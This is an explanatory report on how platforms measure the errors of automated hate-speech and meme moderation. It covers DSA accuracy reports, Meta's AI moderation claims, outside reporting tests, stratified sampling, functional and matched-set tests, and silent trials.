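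Almost half of the complaints about reduced distribution for hateful conduct succeeded. Nearly all of the decisions to reduce distribution were automated, which might explain some of the difference. Facebook also reduces the distribution of posts that do not clearly break its rules, so these decisions may be easier to reverse.

AI could make restorations an even less reliable guide to moderation errors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to more AI. If the system judging appeals makes the same mistakes as the one removing posts, the platform will restore fewer wrongly removed posts and appear more accurate.

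Complaints also reveal some violations that Facebook missed. In the same six months, people asked Facebook about 1.94 million times to review a post again after it had rejected their report, and Facebook then removed 190,252 posts. These figures cover all rules, not just those on hate. They also leave out violations that nobody reported, including hateful memes in private groups where no member objects to them.

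Across all platforms, users have had nearly 50 million moderation decisions overturned in the two years since the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) took effect, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. This figure shows how much a right to appeal can matter, but it doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many other decisions were wrong.

### Accuracy reports under the Digital Services Act

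The DSA requires platforms to report how they use automated moderation and how accurate it is. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must give accuracy figures for each official EU language.

At first, platforms could largely choose what to measure. Meta used an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. In the first half of 2025 this was 4.1 percent for Facebook and Instagram combined. For posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese, with 10.7 percent in English and 23.1 percent in Italian. The rates for all 24 languages are above 4.1 percent, so the combined figure must include many actions that the language figures leave out. Like other figures based on restorations, the overturn rate also depends on how often users appeal. The rate may be higher in Italian than in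 English because Meta made more mistakes in Italian, or because Italian speakers were more persistent in appealing.

The common template for platforms' reports, in force since July 1, 2025, includes the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation, both overall and by language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports, which appeared in early 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. The table shows eight platforms' overall figures. The last column is an estimate of how many of the tested items broke the rules.

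| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
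| YouTube, without ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1.1% |

The estimate works as follows. Let A be accuracy, P precision, R recall and v the share of tested items that broke the rules. The system misses a share v(1 − R) of all items. It correctly flags a share vR, and for every P correct flags there are 1 − P wrong ones, so it wrongly flags a share vR(1 − P)/P. Together these errors must equal 1 − A, which gives

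v = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1 − P)/P)

For TikTok, this is 0.082/0.085, or about 96 percent. On any large platform, most content is permitted, so TikTok probably tested its system on items that its software or its users had already flagged. Such a test would leave out a hateful meme that neither had flagged. TikTok's recall of 94 percent therefore doesn't mean that it catches 94 percent of the violations on its platform.

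Facebook's recall of 52 percent is much lower than TikTok's, but violations made up less than 1 percent of the content Facebook tested, which is closer to an ordinary feed. The published figures don't show whether Facebook has a weaker system or measured recall more honestly.

YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 percent. Of a million items, about 10,800 would break the rules, and the system would catch 16 of them. Its accuracy would be 98.9 percent, the same as that of a program that never flagged anything. A system this poor would be close to useless, so YouTube may have calculated something other than recall in the usual sense.

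Snapchat's reported precision (94 percent), recall (95 percent) and accuracy (84 percent) can't all describe the same set of items, because that precision and recall would put accuracy at about 90 percent or higher. Snapchat might have averaged results from different countries or measured the three rates on different samples. If other platforms did the same, the estimates in the last column are only rough.

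None of these figures is specific to hate speech. On Facebook, software made about half of the EU removals for hateful conduct in early 2025, compared with 81 percent of all removals and more than 99 percent of those for spam. Recall for hateful memes could therefore be much lower than the 52 percent for all violations together.

The breakdown by language was incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, so readers can't tell, for example, whether a system in Belgium works worse in Dutch than in French. Pinterest gave no breakdown.

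Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with an EU database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. The two sources should agree on decisions that platforms made on their own initiative under their terms of service. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions outside advertising but entered only 170,000 in the database, and X reported almost 21 million and entered none. Facebook's two totals were fairly close, at 172 and 184 million. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated, so outsiders can't use it to compare the mistakes of Meta's software with those of its reviewers.

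The DSA also requires independent audits, which Meta publishes with its *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports*. An auditor could provide the outside standard that the platforms' figures lack by relabeling a sample of posts, including ones nobody had flagged.

### What Meta's AI tests show

Meta's move from human reviewers to large language models makes such a standard more important. Meta (2026) gave early test results when it announced in March that it would use more advanced AI for enforcement. The AI found twice as many violations involving adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. User reports of impersonation fell by more than 80 percent for the most frequently impersonated celebrities. Meta also said that the systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online and can adapt to slang, code words and niche subcultures. These abilities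 would help with memes, but none of the results concerned memes or hate speech.

In November, Meta cited results of 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and 10 percent more violations found, but these may not have been new. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites the same two figures from a June 2026 Financial Times story.

Both figures measure the AI relative to humans. If humans make 100 mistakes in a test, the AI makes 87, and if humans find 500 violations, the AI finds 550. Meta's statement does not give the underlying numbers. The 500 could be most of the violations in the test or a small fraction, so readers can't calculate the AI's recall from the comparison.

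An average improvement could also hide a decline on satire. Suppose a test has 1,000 posts, of which 50 are satirical.

| | Human mistakes | AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary posts | 80 | 57 |
| 50 satirical posts | 20 | 30 |
| All posts | 100 | 87 |

The AI could make 13 percent fewer mistakes overall but 50 percent more on satire. It could also make fewer mistakes on satire. According to The Decoder, language models are supposed to understand nuance better than older classifiers, which struggle with satire. Meta would have to publish separate results for satire to show whether they do.

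The comparison may also depend on which model Meta tested. The company had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the training data included human reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals. The data may therefore include the reviewers' mistakes about satire.

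The Meta employees who complained to the Guardian about wrongful removals also said the AI struggles particularly with nuance outside English and that affected users have few ways to appeal, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). One employee, quoted by Harrison Dupré, said it is hard to reach someone at Meta who can help with a "highly nuanced case", even for people with contacts there. Staff also described "skeleton teams" after heavy layoffs.

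These employees can see failures that never appear in public reports, and their description fits what researchers have found about satire and counter-speech. However, they probably hear about mistakes more often than correct decisions, and they gave no error rate or figures for memes. Their account and Meta's can both be true if the AI makes fewer mistakes on average but more on posts that require context, or if mistakes have become harder to correct.

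The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate. Meta may be taking down many more accounts, but more people may also have heard of the group and reported their cases to it. The figures cover accounts, so they can't show how often Meta wrongly removes a meme.

### Tests by outside groups

Outsiders can test a platform by reporting content and checking whether the platform removes it. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, did this on Instagram in January and February 2026. Its researchers used the ordinary reporting tool to flag 150 accounts and 103 posts that they considered violations. Instagram removed 7 percent of these 253 items, or about 18, according to Israel National News.

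Most of the items were accounts, and Instagram may require more evidence to remove an account than a post. But even if all of the roughly 18 removals were posts, more than 80 percent of the reported posts stayed up. This is a serious problem for a company that now relies more on user reports.

The researchers could report only what was still online, so the 7 percent is not Instagram's recall. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful memes, Instagram removes some automatically, and researchers report all the rest, of which Instagram removes 7 percent. If it automatically removed 900, it would remove 7 of the 100 reported, catching 907 in total. If it automatically removed only 100, it would remove 63 of the 900 reported, catching 163 in total.

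The result also depends on the ADL's judgment of what breaks Instagram's rules. The researchers looked for white supremacist and other extremist material, and Meta might argue that some of it was permitted. The Jerusalem Post reports that Meta rejects claims that its 2025 policy changes fueled a rise in antisemitic content. Reporting results for posts and accounts separately, and having people outside both organizations review each item, would help show whether Instagram missed violations or applied a narrower rule. The test would still not measure false positives, because the researchers reported only material they wanted Instagram to remove.

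## How should a detector be tested so that its costly errors show?

The ADL could report only what was still on Instagram. A platform can also examine the posts it removed and the ones nobody reported, so it can measure both kinds of error. It could do so in seven steps:

1. Decide which rule the detector enforces and what happens to the posts it flags.
2. Sample live posts, including those the detector leaves alone.
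3. Have several people label each post in its context.
4. Count the errors at the threshold the platform actually uses.
5. Break the errors down by type of speech, target group and language.
6. Compare the cost of the misses with the cost of the wrong removals.
7. Repeat the test as posts and rules change.

The platform should first specify the rule the detector enforces and the action it triggers, because automatic removal requires much higher precision than a review queue. It also has to decide whether the test covers all visible posts or only those that users have reported. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the Act does not specify which.

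The platform can choose posts at random or favor those that get more attention. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) did both in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, using tweets from a single day. For each of eight languages, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 in proportion to early likes, replies and shares. They estimate that 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful. HateDay, the earlier and smaller study of the same day, found 0.7 percent, but its average also includes four country samples.

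### Sampling by score band

Precision is easy to estimate, since the platform only has to label a random sample of the flagged posts. Misses are much harder to count because they are scattered among the huge number of posts that the detector did not flag.

Suppose a detector leaves a million posts up and 200 of them, or 0.02 percent, are hateful. A random sample of 10,000 contains two hateful posts on average, but about one sample in seven contains none, and from a sample with four the platform would estimate 400 misses. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 141, or about 70 percent of the true number. By the formula that Wei and colleagues use, the platform would need to label about 480,000 posts to be 95 percent sure of getting within 20 percent of the true rate.

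It can do better by sampling high-scoring posts at a higher rate. In this invented example, it divides the million posts into three score bands and again labels 10,000.

| Score band | Posts | Hateful posts | Posts labeled | Hateful posts found, on average | Each one found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 1% | 10,000 | 120 | 2,000 | 24 | 5 |
| Next 9% | 90,000 | 60 | 3,000 | 2 | 30 |
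| Lowest 90% | 900,000 | 20 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 180 |

The platform labels one in five posts from the top band, so each hateful post it finds there counts as five. Weighting posts this way corrects for the oversampling, so the estimate is still 200 on average, but its standard deviation falls from 141 to about 76. A random sample would need about 34,000 labels to be as precise.

The scores affect only which posts are labeled, so a poor scoring model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. To decide how to divide the labels among the bands, Wei and colleagues recommend first labeling a small pilot sample in each. The ideal number of labels for a band is proportional to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of posts in it and p is the share that are hateful. Here that gives about 1,400, 3,000 and 5,500 labels, close to the numbers in the table.

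In a test on personal attacks in six Reddit communities, the method needed 15 to 42 percent fewer labels than random sampling. Attacks made up 1.5 to 7 percent of the visible comments there, which made them far more common than the misses in this example. In another field, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a test of a model that finds paragraphs about wages. Sampling equally from ten score bands cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

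The lowest band is the weak point, because about nine samples in ten contain no hateful post from it, and a single such post adds 180 to the estimate. Memes in a code that the detector does not recognize probably end up there. Ignoring low scores would not help, but using a second model's scores to form the bands could, if that model can recognize some of the codes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Pinterest, where an item's chance of selection depends on its views and its risk score. The system raised the share of violations in the samples 6 to 11 times. But in a simulation, favoring risky items too strongly made the margin of error almost three times as wide as moderate weighting did.

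The estimate of misses also gives the recall. If the detector correctly flagged 300 hateful posts and missed an estimated 200, its recall is about 60 percent. With 10,000 labels, two standard deviations either side of 200 is roughly 50 to 350 misses, which puts recall between 46 and 86 percent. Four times as many labels would narrow this to between 52 and 71 percent. The platform should report this range alongside the precision, both measured at the threshold it uses.

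### Context, AI labels and disagreement

Annotators should see what users saw, including the accompanying post and the thread below it, but not the detector's score, which might influence them. A second group could label the meme alone. When the detector misjudges a meme and this group does too, the detector probably needs more information, but if the group judges it correctly, the detector could have done so as well.

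AI can do much of the labeling. Pinterest uses a multimodal model and estimates that it cuts the cost per label by about 95 percent. But when hateful posts are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false cases than real ones. If an AI labeler wrongly calls 0.1 percent of permitted posts hateful, it will report about ten false cases and two real ones in 10,000 random unflagged posts.

Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction. If m is the measured rate, f the labeler's false positive rate and r its recall, the true rate is (m − f)/(r − f). With f at 0.1 percent and r at 90 percent, a measured rate of 0.118 percent gives a true rate of 0.02 percent. But if f is 0.11 percent, the true rate is 0.009 percent. For events this rare, it is safer to have people check every post the AI labels hateful, plus a sample of the rest.

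People also disagree about which memes are hateful. Kiela et al. and Xing et al. dropped disputed memes from their datasets, but a platform's test should keep them and record each annotator's vote.

Suppose five people label 100 removed posts. All five call 50 of the posts hateful, three of the five call another 40 hateful, and nobody calls the last 10 hateful. By majority vote, 90 of the removals were correct. If each post counts by its share of hateful votes, the figure is 74 (50 + 40 × 3/5). The most useful report would give all three numbers: 50 clearly correct removals, 40 disputed ones and 10 clear mistakes. The platform might then decide to send posts like the disputed 40 to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically.

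Annotators sometimes disagree because one was careless, which a second look will settle, and sometimes because the rule is unclear. When widely viewed items repeatedly turn up as violations in Pinterest's samples, experts decide whether the policy is ambiguous, a new kind of abuse has appeared or the labeler made a mistake. For reclaimed slurs and in-jokes, the annotators should include members of the group concerned, and the report should show their votes separately, since outsiders could outvote the people who understand the joke.

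### Breaking the errors down

A detector can do well on average but fail for one group or language. Tonneau and colleagues found in *HateDay* that the groups attacked in academic datasets differ from those attacked in random tweets, so a dataset average may be a poor measure of how well a detector works for the groups that need protection most.

One sample can supply many breakdowns, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three types of speech (satire, counter-speech and everything else), ten target groups and 24 languages make 720 combinations. At 300 posts each, the platform would need 216,000 posts. It would have to choose the most important combinations in advance and pool several months of samples for others. Even then, a live sample may contain only a few sarcastic replies in Slovenian.

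Functional tests, an idea from software engineering, help show how a detector handles rare types of speech. Each one checks a single ability with examples written for the purpose. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created 29 such tests for text, based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that when people quote someone to call them out, the system flags the quotation.

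Eighteen of the tests cover different expressions of hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 cover permitted sentences that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants" as a contrast to "I hate immigrants". Röttger and colleagues created most of the 3,728 cases by inserting the names of seven groups into templates. They kept only cases whose label at least four of five annotators confirmed.

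They tested two commercial tools and two versions of BERT, an early language model, trained on different sets of tweets. The table shows the percentage of cases each classified correctly.

| Model | All hateful cases | Counter-speech that quotes hate | Counter-speech that refers to hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first training set | 75.5 | 26.6 | 29.1 |
| BERT, second training set | 65.5 | 32.9 | 29.8 |
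| Perspective | 89.5 | 15.6 | 18.4 |
| SiftNinja | 9.0 | 79.8 | 79.4 |

Perspective caught the most hate but wrongly flagged more than 80 percent of the counter-speech. SiftNinja did much better on counter-speech only because it flagged so little overall. It flagged about 20 percent of the counter-speech and 9 percent of the hate, so hateful posts were more likely to stay up than posts objecting to hate. The first BERT model correctly classified about 35 percent of the template cases that mention women, compared with 69 to 74 percent for each of the other groups.

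These results are from December 2020 and January 2021 and depend on the cut-off, which was 50 percent for Perspective. Later models do better on counter-speech in text. GPT-4 flagged about 9 percent of the replies in the 2024 test by Gligorić and colleagues, though that test used different replies.

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. A model that correctly classifies the test sentence "Statements like that are deeply hurtful" may still fail on an angry teenager's screenshot. *HateCheck* also leaves out humor, because their interviewees disagreed about when a joke is hateful. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages and keeps counter-speech, but drops reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages.

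### Functional tests for memes

Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *FBHM*, apply the same idea to memes. They made 500 memes covering 25 functions, among them misspelled slurs, visual metaphors and insincere praise. Five of the functions, including counter-speech, cover permitted content for contrast. The team then produced a version of each meme for ten groups, changing only the group, so researchers can see whether a model treats the same joke differently when it is about Muslims rather than men.

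A Qwen3 model fine-tuned on Hateful Memes had a macro-F1 of 74 percent on that benchmark and 46 percent on the new memes. GPT-5-mini, without fine-tuning, scored 74 and 50 percent. Flagging every new test meme as hateful would score 40 percent, because two thirds of them are. Qwen3, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini repeatedly mistook counter-speech for hate. Harmless text in oddly mixed capitals, such as "DisABLED In FULL Ass SUNDAy MOde", caused even more false positives.

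Bhaskar and colleagues then used 500 of the memes to learn small adjustments to the fine-tuned model's internal activity, which raised its score from 46 to 74 percent. The remaining memes, used for testing, had the same 25 functions, so the gain may not carry over to techniques outside the list. Swapping one group for another can also change a meme's meaning. When a researcher rechecked 200 of the memes, one that was supposed to be counter-speech about disabled people seemed hateful. The researcher agreed with the label in 188 cases, so such problems seem uncommon.

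### Matched sets of hate, satire and replies

FBHM varies the target while keeping the joke the same. To test whether a detector understands the author's attitude, a platform needs to keep the target and vary the attitude. It could build sets of three memes:

- The hateful meme shows pupils writing with their left hands, with the caption "Keep left-handers out of our schools".
- The satire uses the same picture and caption and adds "Yesterday one of them smudged the ink. We have told the army."
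- The reply is a screenshot of the hateful meme under the words "Someone sent this to my daughter. She is left-handed and she is staying."

Each permitted version keeps both the hostile sentence and the picture, unlike a benign confounder, which removes one of them. Real memes that the platform has removed would make good starting points. Satirists and members of the targeted groups could write the other versions, along with separate replies that correct facts, ask questions or point out hypocrisy. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity describe a precedent for text, a collection in which staff of non-governmental organizations wrote replies to hate in English, French and Italian. They also warn that translation can lose cultural context, so each language should have some sets of its own.

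The writers must keep superficial cues from revealing which versions are permitted. If only the permitted versions contain screenshots, a detector can learn to treat screenshots as harmless. Some hateful memes in the test should therefore be screenshots with approving comments, and others should carry a laughing emoji or the word "satire". All versions of a meme should be kept together in either the training data or the test. Several annotators should judge each version without seeing the other versions, and the results should preserve their disagreements.

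Suppose a detector judges 300 sets and flags 240 of the hateful memes, 120 of the satires and 90 of the replies. It is right about 80 percent of the hateful memes, 60 percent of the satires and 70 percent of the replies, or 70 percent overall. A program that flags nothing would score 67 percent overall, so the test should also count the sets in which the detector gets all three memes right. That program would get no complete sets right, while the detector could get anywhere from 10 to 60 percent of them right.

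The scores within a set show what kind of failure occurred. If the hateful meme scores highest but all three are above the threshold, a higher threshold might fix the problem. If the satire scores higher than the hateful meme, no threshold can separate them correctly. A detector that clears one satire for the wrong reason may well flag the next, so the test could also require the detector to identify whom the meme attacks and how, as ExPO-HM does. *Beyond Accuracy* treats a correct verdict with flawed reasoning as a separate error.

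Testers can use matched sets to estimate how often a detector flags satire, but they need the live sample to estimate how much satire users post. The live sample should also show whether real satire is harder to judge than the examples written for the test.

### Comparing two detectors

Suppose a million posts include 5,000 hateful ones and 19,900 pieces of satire or counter-speech. Detector A has a recall of 60 percent and flags 10 percent of the satire and counter-speech. Detector B has a recall of 50 percent and flags 1 percent of the satire and counter-speech. Each detector flags 0.1 percent of the other 975,100 posts.

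| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Hateful posts missed | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Satire and counter-speech flagged | 1,990 | 199 |
| Other permitted posts flagged | 975 | 975 |
| Precision | 50% | 68% |

A catches 500 more hateful posts than B but wrongly flags 1,791 more pieces of satire or counter-speech. A is therefore better only if missing a hateful post is more than about 3.6 times as bad as wrongly removing one of these pieces (1,791 / 500). In the survey by Lammerts and colleagues, users minded a miss about 1.7 times as much as a wrong flag, which would favor B.

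A benchmark without satire would rank A first whatever the ratio. With 500 hateful memes and 500 ordinary ones, A would get about 800 right and B about 750, a lead of 5 percentage points. Adding satire and counter-speech in their natural proportion would hardly change this, because they make up only 2 percent of the permitted posts on this platform. The benchmark would contain about ten such posts, and A would flag one of them. It would have 50 hateful memes for every piece of satire or counter-speech, while the platform has four such pieces for every hateful post.

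The break-even ratio depends on how much satire and counter-speech there is. With half as much, it would be 1.8. It also weights all misses equally. If the 500 extra posts that A catches include most of the calls for violence, a platform might reasonably choose A despite the extra wrong removals. Before choosing either, the platform should try other thresholds, because B might reach a recall of 60 percent at a lower threshold and still flag less satire than A.

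### Sending uncertain posts to people

The comparison changes if people check the flagged posts before the platform removes them. Suppose reviewers have time for 4,000 checks per million posts and always decide correctly. B flags 3,674 posts, so the reviewers can check them all and find 2,500 hateful ones. A flags 5,965, so reviewers who take them in random order check about two thirds and find about 2,010 hateful ones. B now catches more hateful posts than A despite its lower recall, although reviewing A's highest-scoring posts first could reverse the result again.

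When the number of reviewers is fixed, their time is best spent on posts where an automatic decision would probably do the most harm. If a miss counts as 5 units of harm and a wrong removal as 10, as before, a correct review prevents 3 units of expected harm on a post with a 60 percent chance of being hateful and only 0.5 on one with a 10 percent chance. But if the second post reaches 20 times as many people, reviewing it prevents 10 units, so it should be reviewed first.

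Tonneau and colleagues simulated a queue of this kind on their tweets, in which reviewers started with tweets that seemed hateful and had already attracted attention. Even GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only at very low precision. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent that the best conventional models scored highest, so people could find many of them by reviewing a small share of the tweets.

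The moderators that X reported having in 2023 prevented an average of 24.5 percent of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80 percent in English would have cost about 1.3 percent of the company's annual revenue. About 1,000 moderators achieved a large reduction in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many. A test that leaves out staffing would therefore not capture much of the reason users in some languages see more hate.

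The simulation assumes that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears, and it covers only text. It measures how much hate reviewers would stop but not how often they would remove satire, which a platform needs to know. The "two buttons" meme went to two human moderators and was still removed. A platform can find such failures by sending matched sets through the whole moderation process and scoring the final decision and the time it took.

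### Silent trials and repeated tests

In a silent trial, a new detector scores live posts while the old one still makes the decisions. The platform records what the new detector would have done and has people label a sample of the posts. This tests the new detector on current memes without letting it wrongly remove any.

Most labels should go to posts where the two detectors disagree, because the other posts do not affect the comparison. If A flags everything that B flags, they disagree on 2,291 posts per million, so a random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about two disagreements. If the platform instead labeled 1,000 of the disagreements, it would find about 218 hateful posts and 782 permitted ones. Those counts would place the break-even ratio between roughly 3.1 and 4.2, which is precise enough for many decisions.

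The new detector must score posts before the old one removes them, or the trial will leave out the hate that the old detector catches. If the new detector finds a credible threat that the old one missed, someone should review the post immediately rather than leave it up for the sake of the experiment. A silent trial can't show how users will react. People may appeal or stop posting, and those who post hate may look for new ways to disguise it. After the trial, the platform could let the detector act on a small share of posts and watch for these effects before using it everywhere.

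Platforms do not seem to have published a silent trial of a hateful-meme detector. The closest example is Pinterest's checks on its measurement system. Pinterest uses an AI labeler for a policy only after comparing its results with the majority vote of three people, and it continues to send a random part of each sample to human reviewers. When it updates the model that supplies the risk scores, it runs the old and new versions side by side to check that their estimates match. None of these labels lead to action against a post, so the checks do not test removal decisions.

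Pinterest has repeated its measurements daily for over a year. Measurements must be repeated because scoring models go out of date. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a badly outdated model widened the margin of error by 63 percent, although the estimate stayed correct on average. Functional tests also go out of date and need new formats and codes. When a platform changes its rules, it should also relabel some old posts under the new ones. Otherwise it can't tell whether the detector has improved or the definition of an error has changed.

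### Cost, privacy and secrecy

This testing can be expensive. If three people each spend a minute labeling each of 40,000 posts, the work takes 2,000 hours and costs $40,000 at $20 an hour. Doing this in 24 languages would cost $960,000 per round, which is a small expense for Meta but could ruin a small forum. Wei and colleagues note that under EU law an excessive reporting burden can interfere with the freedom to run a business, which is one reason they want more efficient sampling. A smaller platform could use shared functional tests and measure its misses only in its main language.

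Privacy is harder to reconcile with good labels. Annotators need context to recognize counter-speech, but that context may be a conversation whose participants never expected strangers to read it. Pinterest gives its labeler the content without the user's identity and limits how long it keeps the samples. Tonneau and colleagues published labels and tweet IDs but not the text. To break down results by target group, a platform only needs to record whom a post is about, so it doesn't have to guess the author's religion or sexuality. The author's identity does matter for reclaimed slurs, but volunteers could contribute their own posts for that part of the test.

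Platforms also have reasons to keep tests secret. People who post hate could study the examples to learn what gets through, and developers could train a detector to pass the tests. Bhaskar and colleagues plan to restrict their memes to vetted researchers and moderation professionals because they fear misuse. But secrecy also protects platforms from criticism. Pinterest, for example, does not publish its actual prevalence figures for sensitive policies. As a reasonable compromise, platforms could publish the method, the error rates and retired test memes, and let an independent auditor see the current ones.

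The auditor should also draw the sample, because a platform that chooses its own could leave out difficult languages. The platform should have to report misses and wrong removals together.

It is unclear who should decide how much worse one error is than the other. A platform has a financial interest in the answer, and a government might use the power to suppress its critics. Surveys can include the users who bear the harm, but a majority may care little whether a small group is safe or whether its jokes are removed. The test does not require an agreed ratio. The platform could publish the errors of A and B with the break-even ratio, and if it chose A, it would have to explain why it considers a miss more than 3.6 times as bad as a wrong removal.
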